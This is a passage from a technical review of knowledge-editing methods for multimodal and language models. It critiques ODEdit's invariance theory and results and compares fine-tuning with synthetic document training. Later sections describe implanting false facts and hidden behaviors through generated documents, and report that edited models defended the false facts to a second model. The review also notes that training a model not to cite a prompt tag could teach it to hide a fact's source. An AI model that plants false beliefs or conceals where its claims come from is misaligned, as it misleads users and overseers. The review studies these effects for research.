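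Su and colleagues also repeat Lai and Wang's example of why a fixed weight isn't enough. The loss is $|\omega\phi + 1|$, with $\omega$ spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.1, and the worst-case loss is lowest at $\phi = 0$. With a fixed weight $\lambda$ above 0.2, the objective is lowest at $\phi = 0.2/\lambda$ instead. The difference is small when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda = 20$, the solution is $\phi = 0.01$ and its worst-case loss is 1.001, compared with the ideal 1. The weight from the proof would be $0.5/|\phi|$, which grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches 0.

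ODEdit trains a second network to produce this weight, following *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025). That network takes the model's parameters as input and outputs a positive weight. Training alternates between changing the model to lower the whole objective and changing the second network to raise the penalty term.

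The penalty is never negative, so the second step can always raise the term by making the weight larger, and nothing draws the weight towards the value in the proof. Unless the penalty is exactly zero or something limits the network's output, the best weight is infinite. Wang, Lai and Zhong avoid this by assuming that the parameters stay within a bounded set, which they note is true on computers because floating-point numbers have a maximum. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps must determine how large the weight gets.

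ODEdit's convergence theorem does not guarantee that the parameters end up near a minimum. In the theorem, the $k$-th step has length exactly $1/k^p$, with $p > 1$. The total length of the steps is therefore finite (about 1.64 for $p = 2$), so the parameters must converge whatever the objective is.

Lai and Wang state another requirement, which Su and colleagues leave out. The guarantee covers the test environments only if the training environments include them. For editing, the training set must therefore cover every kind of rewording and picture on which the edit will be tested, and anyone who had such a training set would have little need for the theorem.

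### Where the environments come from

Su and colleagues define the environments as all the causal associations that can occur in test prompts. They approximate the averages over $\omega$ by sampling from "the environment distribution", which they don't define. They also don't say which part of the edited model corresponds to $\omega$.

The training data contain few possible environments. One record in the paper's appendix has the prompt "A photo of", the rewording "Provide a brief overview of the image content", one picture and one substitute picture, which could make at most four combinations. MEND learns from many edits before use, so all the original inputs could form one environment and all the altered inputs another. But WISE trains on each new edit separately, so each environment would contain a single example.

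ODEdit takes its altered inputs from the benchmark's training set, but WISE learns the test fact itself, and each record has only one rewording and one substitute picture. If WISE with ODEdit trained on those, the generality test would no longer use new inputs. The paper doesn't explain where else the altered inputs could have come from.

Even with more environments, IRM may not remove the shortcuts that matter in editing, because it can identify a spurious link only if the link's strength varies between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text classification, therefore builds its training environments by varying the strength of the spurious correlations. But every paraphrase of the question about Danielle Darrieux's mother language mentions Darrieux and has the answer "English". A link from her name to "English" works equally well in all of them,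 so IRM cannot identify it as spurious. Other questions about her would expose the shortcut, but the locality questions in the example record are about the Mexican civil war and a picture of a sport.

The penalty may also duplicate the edit loss. If $w$ scales the logits, as in the original method, and the new answer leads its only rival by 2 logits, the gradient with respect to $w$ is −0.24. With a lead of 5 logits, it is −0.03. Making the new answer more certain therefore lowers the penalty, and the ordinary loss already encourages that. In the regression example, IRM has to give up accuracy to get a stable rule. A factual edit requires no such sacrifice, because every equivalent input has the same right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues note that ordinary training makes sense when one model can be right in all environments, although it needs data from many of them. They also distinguish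 IRM, which is meant to discover unknown invariances, from data augmentation, which enforces known ones, and the invariance wanted in editing is already known.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) also prove more general limits on IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others changes with the environment. In the linear case, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that depends on the unstable features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss. Two environments can therefore handle at most one unstable feature, but a reworded prompt and a new picture may differ from the originals in length, vocabulary, background, lighting and much else.

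For nonlinear models, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training environments and all the features everywhere else. Almost all the training data fall near those environments, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor acts like an ordinarily trained one, and if the unstable features' correlation with the label is reversed there, it gets nearly everything wrong. The paper concludes that IRM fundamentally doesn't improve on ordinary training in this setting.

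This result shows that a predictor can have a low penalty without being invariant, but not that training will find such a predictor. Two environments were enough on the colored digits. The analysis also assumes unlimited data from each environment, which favors IRM, and an editor that trains on one rewording is in a much worse position.

Later experiments with IRM had mixed results. Lai and Wang trained models to recognize smiling faces when smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training scored 64.0% on the test, IRM 82.5% and IRM with total variation 83.5%. But when the task was to predict house prices for a later period than the training data, IRM had a squared error of 0.82, almost twice the 0.44 of ordinary training. Adding total variation reduced IRM's error to 0.44, the same as ordinary training.

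Wang, Lai and Zhong report that learning the penalty weight improves the results further, but their tables don't include ordinary training. On the smiling faces, the learned weight raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.4%. Lai and Wang had reported 83.5% without a learned weight, on what appears to be the same task. Although Lai is an author of both papers, their baseline figures differ by 6 points, about three times the gain from learning the weight.

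If the environment theory explained ODEdit's effect, more paraphrases should help. Su and colleagues tried this with MEND on BLIP-2's captions. Generality was 64.4% with one paraphrase and 63.6% with several, and reliability fell from 79.4% to 76.8%. They suggest that several paraphrases introduce noisy variations, which might lead to spurious correlations. However, IRM relies on such variation to identify spurious correlations during training. The difference in generality is small and could be chance, but the experiment doesn't support the theory.

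### Gains, null results and losses

Su and colleagues added ODEdit to four editors and tested them on MMEdit. Besides WISE and MEND, they used T-Patcher, which adds a few trainable neurons to a layer, and UniKE, which combines changes to the model's internal memory with an external memory. The table shows generality for single edits, in percent.

| Model | Editor | Questions | Questions with ODEdit | Captions | Captions with ODEdit |
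|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | WISE | 83.33 | 83.33 | 85.93 | 87.33 |
| BLIP-2 | MEND | 97.20 | 97.20 | 62.80 | 64.40 |
| BLIP-2 | T-Patcher | 77.82 | 80.47 | 72.75 | 74.28 |
| BLIP-2 | UniKE | 87.18 | 89.34 | 73.84 | 75.49 |
| MiniGPT-4 | WISE | 100.00 | 97.50 | 91.58 | 90.04 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MEND | 96.00 | 97.00 | 74.60 | 74.20 |
| MiniGPT-4 | T-Patcher | 68.79 | 72.11 | 68.95 | 70.98 |
| MiniGPT-4 | UniKE | 81.29 | 83.23 | 70.41 | 71.58 |

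Generality rises in eleven cases, stays the same in two and falls in three. The median change is a gain of about 1.5 points, and the largest is 3.3. ODEdit consistently improves all four measures for UniKE but not for WISE or MEND, although Su and colleagues write that the improvement is consistent throughout. With WISE on MiniGPT-4's questions, generality falls by 2.5 points while image locality rises from 52.15% to 62.14%, so the edit has become narrower. With WISE on BLIP-2's questions, generality doesn't change and image locality falls from 16.89% to 13.83%.

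Some of the gains in generality come from edits that work better on original and altered inputs alike. On BLIP-2's questions, ODEdit raises UniKE's generality by 2.16 points and its reliability by 2.26, so the gap between original and altered inputs, which an invariance objective is supposed to close, barely changes, going from 7.1 points to 7.2. The gap does shrink for T-Patcher on MiniGPT-4's questions, from 1.8 points to 0.3.

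The ablations suggest that most of ODEdit's benefit comes from the kernel distance. The ablation scores match those of UniKE on BLIP-2. Removing the generality risk lowers generality from 89.34% to 86.59% on questions and from 75.49% to 71.24% on captions, with almost no change in reliability. UniKE by itself scores higher than this, at 87.18% and 73.84%. The rest of ODEdit, including the total-variation penalty, therefore seems to lower generality slightly, while the kernel distance raises it by a larger amount.

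Su and colleagues also report that a learned penalty weight did better than fixed weights such as 0.0001 and 0.01. Setting the weight to zero would show more directly whether the penalty helps. The choice of distance isn't critical. With MEND on BLIP-2's captions, a contrastive loss gave 63.8% generality and 89.9% image locality, compared with 64.4% and 86.1% for the kernel distance.

ODEdit helps UniKE more as edits accumulate. On BLIP-2's questions, the gain in generality grows from 2.2 points after one edit to 3.3 after five and 4.7 after ten. For WISE on questions, the gain in generality is gone after ten edits. ODEdit raises generality from 34.8% to 43.5% after five edits, but after ten it is 24.2% with ODEdit and 24.6% without. ODEdit still raises reliability after ten edits, from 28.5% to 43.3%, so the new answers hold better on the exact inputs but not on altered ones.

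Memory use is high because the second network takes the edited layer's parameters as its input. For WISE, it rises from 28 to 48 GB on BLIP-2 and from 37 to 69 GB on MiniGPT-4. For MEND on BLIP-2, it rises from 15 to 36 GB.

MEND trained for 45,000 steps with ODEdit and only 25,000 without it. Each step also took longer with ODEdit, so the whole run took about twice as long. Su and colleagues treat the longer training as a drawback, but it also weakens the comparison, since some of MEND's 1.6-point gain on captions could come from the extra steps.

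### Two papers, different baselines

The ODEdit and ASAM papers both use MMEdit and report averages over five runs of plain WISE and plain MEND, so their baselines should be close, but some are far apart. The table gives the plain editors' generality, in percent, and the change that each paper reports from its own method, in percentage points.

| Model, editor and task | Plain editor, ODEdit paper | Plain editor, ASAM paper | Gap between papers | Change with ODEdit | Change with ASAM |
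|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, WISE, questions | 83.33 | 84.80 | 1.47 | 0.00 | +9.17 |
| BLIP-2, WISE, captions | 85.93 | 82.54 | 3.39 | +1.40 | +3.68 |
| BLIP-2, MEND, questions | 97.20 | 94.17 | 3.03 | 0.00 | +0.48 |
| BLIP-2, MEND, captions | 62.80 | 60.30 | 2.50 | +1.60 | +2.30 |
| MiniGPT-4, WISE, questions | 100.00 | 98.86 | 1.14 | −2.50 | +0.14 |
| MiniGPT-4, WISE, captions | 91.58 | 83.01 | 8.57 | −1.54 | +0.35 |
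| MiniGPT-4, MEND, questions | 96.00 | 95.41 | 0.59 | +1.00 | +0.39 |
| MiniGPT-4, MEND, captions | 74.60 | 59.60 | 15.00 | −0.40 | +1.80 |

In five of the eight rows, the gap between the papers is larger than any gain in that row. For MEND on MiniGPT-4's captions, the gap is 15 points, more than any gain that either paper reports for single edits. ASAM raises MEND's generality there to 61.4%, still 13 points below plain MEND in the other paper.

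The results for repeated edits disagree even more. In the ODEdit experiments, WISE preserves less than 1% of answers to unrelated text questions after ten edits to BLIP-2. In *Beyond Binary Edits*, it preserves 84% to 89% after 100 edits. This is probably because the two groups used different settings for the rule that chooses between the original weights and the edited copy.

Differences in the test data probably don't explain the gaps between the two papers' results. SERAC's generality and image locality on BLIP-2 match to the first decimal place, so the figures come either from the same scoring method or from the same source. Differences in learning rates, training steps or the choice of layer could explain the results that don't match, and MEND's training schedule shows how much these settings can vary within a single paper.

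A gain within one paper can still be real, because the plain and modified editors may share all their other settings. But a badly tuned editor leaves more room for improvement, and an added loss term can make up for a poor learning rate without making the model treat equivalent inputs more alike. Su and colleagues report that all their improvements are statistically significant. A test over repeated runs accounts only for random variation between them, so it can't detect a poor setting they all share.

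The two sets of results also don't show which method is better. On BLIP-2's questions, WISE reaches 93.97% with ASAM and 83.33% with ODEdit, while on MiniGPT-4's captions it reaches 83.36% with ASAM and 90.04% with ODEdit. ODEdit's higher score on the captions reflects the difference in baselines, since ODEdit made WISE worse on that task. A fair comparison would require running plain WISE, ASAM and ODEdit from the same code, with the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort.

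## Training on many varied texts instead of adding a penalty

ODEdit and ASAM change the loss. The alternative is to keep the loss unchanged and train on the new fact in many forms. When every form has the same target, this is already an invariance objective on the output, as in the training of KnowledgeEditor and MEND. But varied texts can also include passages where the fact matters and the right continuation isn't the new object. A penalty on disagreement can't be applied to those passages.

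### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

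| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the usual order | 9.7 |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, usual order | 41 |
| One wording, five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

Models trained on a single biography per person could recite it almost perfectly, so the failures weren't failures of memory. To see what the models had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the hidden state at different points in the text. With one biography per person, a classifier could name the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had learned that someone with this birthday and university works at this company, but not that Anya Briar Forger does. COIN later called a similar problem context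 reliance. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers got nearly every fact right before any of the facts had appeared in the text, so the model had tied them to the person's name.

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. Edits that consist of a single statement can't benefit from shuffling, because they have no sentence order to change.

The scores in the table are a poor guide to current chat models, which have seen vast numbers of questions before anyone edits them. Even in these experiments, adding questions about half the people to the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with only one biography per person. Practice at retrieving other facts can therefore make a fact retrievable, as varied wording can.

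*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares training on requests for facts with training on extra paraphrases. Its 300 test facts appeared in training only as statements, while some of the other facts also appeared in five forms that request the answer. The model was then tested on forms that were absent from training. In a list format, its accuracy was 0% when none of the other facts appeared as requests, 38.1% when 5% of them did, and 74.4% when 20% did. When that 5% appeared as extra declarative paraphrases instead, accuracy was 0.3%. The paraphrases were of other facts, so this doesn't show what rewording the tested facts would have done.

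In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), training repeatedly on the same sentence was enough for the model to recall a fact and answer paraphrased questions about it. It wasn't enough for questions that apply the fact, combine it with another or ask about a counterfactual, and more repetition didn't consistently help. Training on restatements, question-answer pairs and implications reduced the accuracy gap to 3–4 points. Varied recall and paraphrase prompts alone also helped, so the gain didn't come only from practice on the kinds of question in the test.

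Paraphrases help partly by preventing overfitting. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance rose for about 20 exposures to a single text and then fell sharply, but with nine paraphrases it kept improving until about 40. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and slightly harmed one with 1 billion. Larger batches, which mix in more unrelated text at each step, also prevented most of the decline. At the largest batch size, paraphrases slightly worsened recall of the facts. ODEdit's extra paraphrases didn't help either.

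### Ordinary fine-tuning as an editing method

Fine-tuning on one statement usually makes a poor edit. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) tested how much they could improve such edits without a specialized editor. They applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J together, changing the training data in stages. First they computed the loss only on the new object. Then they added 15 copies of each edit with random words in front, such as "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". Finally they added 20 unrelated facts per edit that the model was supposed to keep. The table shows the results, in percent, under CounterFact's lenient scoring rule.

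| Training | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| New object only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| With random words in front | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| With unrelated facts as well | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The random words raised generality by 30 points and the unrelated facts raised locality by 34, with no new term in the loss. Adding a loss that favors the new object over the old one brought no improvement.

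Gangadhar and Stratos call the copies paraphrases, but none of them rewords the edit. Some of CounterFact's test prompts begin with an unrelated sentence, as the copies do, so the model was trained on something very close to the test. On zsRE, whose paraphrases really are rewordings, the copies raised generality from 91.7% to 98.7%, but plain fine-tuning on whole sentences had already reached 98.9%. The experiment shows that data can make an edit hold when text comes before it, but it is much weaker evidence that data can make an edit hold when the prompt is reworded.

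The edited model also wrote badly, and a measure of its text's variety fell from 622 to 352. Adding a loss on Wikipedia text, which MEMIT did not need, raised the measure to 609 and lowered the combined editing score by only 1.7 points.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes fine-tuning's bad reputation partly to the training schedule. Researchers usually train a model on one fact until it has learned it, then move to the next. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that cycling through all the edits in small batches, as in ordinary training, worked substantially better. Papers that compare a new method for many edits with one-fact-at-a-time fine-tuning may therefore exaggerate the new method's advantage. This doesn't affect comparisons on single edits.

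An edit written in several wordings has to be tested on other wordings to show that it generalizes. *User as Engram* (2026), which stores facts about a user as small local edits, reports 50% success on paraphrases after writing a fact in one phrasing and 100% after writing it in five. But the test used the same five phrasings and covered only four facts.

### Documents that take the fact for granted

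Synthetic document fine-tuning varies the text much more than paraphrasing does. Slocum and colleagues' version starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises the documents. The model being edited then continues training on them as if they were ordinary web text.

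Suppose the new fact is that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the real figure is 350°F. One training document might be a chapter for apprentice bakers and another a safety notice for a commercial kitchen. The text after each mention differs, so the model can't lower the loss just by learning to produce "450" after "cakes".

Slocum and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts in four groups:

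- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS.
- False versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join LIV Golf in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Each fact had its own model, trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The two baselines were the best of 20 persuasive system prompts and AlphaEdit, with the description of the false world broken into single-sentence edits.

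Three tests measured generality. The edited model had to do a task in which the fact mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven; answer questions about the fact's consequences; and estimate quantities that depend on it indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Document training and prompting made the model use most of the facts, apart from the egregious ones, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

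That comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is built to change one object for one subject. Many of the claims had long subjects and objects, like the exact margin of a vote on an abortion amendment in Kansas. Slocum and colleagues report that short edits of these claims lost the context that held the story together, while long ones blurred the key. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help. The result shows that AlphaEdit can't install a whole narrative, but it leaves open how document training would compare on the short facts that AlphaEdit was made for.

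Prompting did worse than training on documents when something challenged the fact. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In others, it had to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, or argue for four turns with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often gave the fact up, as models prompted with IKE did when users expressed doubt. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model that it was true. Making a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly changed its answers.

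An editor wants this persistence when the correction is true. Here, however, the second model was right and gave good reasons, so a model that ignored all evidence would do best, as with the doubt prompts.

### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the models' hidden states, then applied it to the new facts. After document training, it usually labeled the new fact true and the old one false. But it did the same for prompted models, which stopped asserting the new fact under pressure, so passing this test isn't much evidence that a fact is firmly established in a model.

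In a stricter test, the researchers used the same procedure to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They trained classifiers to distinguish the implanted false facts from true statements, and tested each classifier on a subject missing from its training data. The classifiers identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five false versions of earlier events. The missed facts conflicted least with the model's existing knowledge.

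A classifier's ability to detect a taught fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The training documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the classifier may pick up on that. Including true facts taught in the same way controls for some differences from web text, but probably not this one, since there is less reason to call a real event surprising.

### Which kind of variety matters

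Slocum and colleagues report the most useful experiment for the question of penalties in an appendix. They kept the number of texts at 40,000 and changed only how varied they were, from paraphrases of one description to documents from many different prompts. Variety had a large effect on whether the model used the fact in tasks and indirect reasoning, but little effect on its answers to direct questions about the fact. So paraphrases may be enough for the generality that CounterFact and zsRE measure, while broader generality needs texts that use the fact.

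The number of documents also matters. Models generally began to adopt a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregiously false facts needed more documents and a larger number of different ones. For one such fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%. The probability a model assigned to a false answer before training was a good predictor of whether the training would succeed.

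Even successful edits can depend on the context. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, published in May 2026 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reports that models could state the new facts when asked but often ignored them while doing a task. For example, documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a TypeScript program. Documents about regulators' rules for rewriting TypeScript programs would be more likely to. The most effective remedy was to put the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents, though this made some models much worse as chat assistants. If a fact has to appear in training next to the prompt where it will be needed,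 varied texts haven't made the model treat all relevant inputs alike.

Generated documents can also be less varied than they look. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Apollo's data.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Document training has another side effect besides unprompted mentions of the new fact. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that models trained this way became more willing to believe in unrelated things that don't exist. After training on documents about a hidden behavior, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

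They suspected that the documents interfere with the later training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. In their remedy, grafting, they train the raw model on the documents before that stage and add the resulting weight change to the finished assistant. The table shows averages over five false facts. "Real versus made-up" is the average probability the model gives to real names being real, minus the average probability it gives to made-up names being real. "Consistent preferences" measures how decisively the model prefers one item to another. All scores are out of 100.

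| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false facts | Ability and tool use | Real versus made-up | Consistent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents, finished assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting installs the facts a little less strongly, which could by itself explain why it does less damage. The third row shows the result of stopping training early to test this. Belief fell to about grafting's level, but the model was not repaired, so weaker installation doesn't explain grafting's advantage, at least on this model.

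The tag that Slocum and colleagues put on their documents also reduces the problem. In the experiments on hidden behaviors, it lowered belief in made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7%, but the models also showed the intended behavior less. Apollo dropped the tag because it wanted its models to use the facts more often.

### One training run for many facts

Training a new model for every fact takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that accepts any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the fact the document assumed. After training on thousands of facts, the model received new ones in the tag and had to act on them without mentioning where they came from.

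On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Every fact had 100 documents, so the total amount of training grew with the number of facts. A separate experiment suggests that the number of facts mattered more than the amount of training. With 40 facts, increasing the documents per fact from 1 to 500 raised the rate only from 21% to 32%. This resembles the finding about request forms, where practice with some facts made others easier to retrieve.

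These facts were less secure than those installed by separate document training. The model abandoned them more often when users pushed back and cited the tag more often in practical tasks. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag reduced the citations, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this could teach it to hide the source without strengthening its belief in the fact. The method also leaves the fact in the prompt, so it is closer to an improved IKE than to a change in what the weights store.

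### How the costs compare

The table compares document training with some of the earlier methods. The number of facts is how many the experiments tried in one model, not a known limit.

| Method | Extra text for each fact | Facts in one model | Known or likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRE | 15 sentences | 1,000 | Other subjects suffer about as much as with MEMIT |
| COIN | None beyond the paragraph itself | 256 | May spread a fact to other people (untested) |
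| ASAM | None | 100 | More wrong answers about unrelated pictures |
| Gangadhar and Stratos | 15 random openings, 20 other facts | 10,000 | Repetitive writing without extra Wikipedia text |
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 documents | Usually 1, and 40 in one test | Unprompted mentions of the fact |

Document training uses 20 million tokens per fact, tens of thousands of times as much text as CoRE's few hundred words. Slocum and colleagues estimate that writing the documents costs $16 to $80 per fact, depending on the model that writes them. At those prices, 10,000 facts would cost $160,000 to $800,000 before any training, although plausible facts need fewer distinct documents. Gangadhar and Stratos made 10,000 edits in at most two and a half hours on eight GPUs, or about seven seconds of one GPU's time per edit. Document training makes sense for a few facts that a model has to reason with,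 but it would be a needlessly expensive way to correct a simple list, such as the names of prime ministers.

### The missing comparison

*KItCAT* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing a change in training with more varied data. It corrupts some of the input tokens during training, so the model has to predict the next word from damaged text. This gave some of the benefit of paraphrases with fewer resources, and combining the two gave the best accuracy, which suggests that their effects don't fully overlap. But corruption isn't a penalty on disagreement, and the test was about learning new documents, not replacing old facts. ASAM's comparison with retrieved paraphrases is even weaker evidence.

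No published test seems to compare an invariance objective with document training on the same facts. CoRE and COIN were tested on added sentences and on questions without their original context, but not on writing code for an oven or maintaining a fact in a debate. Slocum and colleagues' main tests don't include the negated prompts that MEMIT failed on, or CounterFact's questions about neighboring subjects. Weight editors haven't solved the problem of superficial edits by themselves, since *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* still listed it as open in November 2026.

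The two approaches also differ in which weights they change and how long they train, so comparing CoRE directly with document training would not show what caused any difference. A better experiment would fine-tune the same model four times with the same amount of compute, on either one repeated statement or varied documents, with and without COIN's context penalty. Short facts such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would suit all four versions. If the penalty helped with the repeated statement but not with the documents, variety would be producing the invariance that the penalty is meant to produce. The tests should include prompts with "is not" and questions about Darrieux's birthplace, because training on 40,000 documents written as if she grew up speaking English could also teach a model to say "English" far too often.
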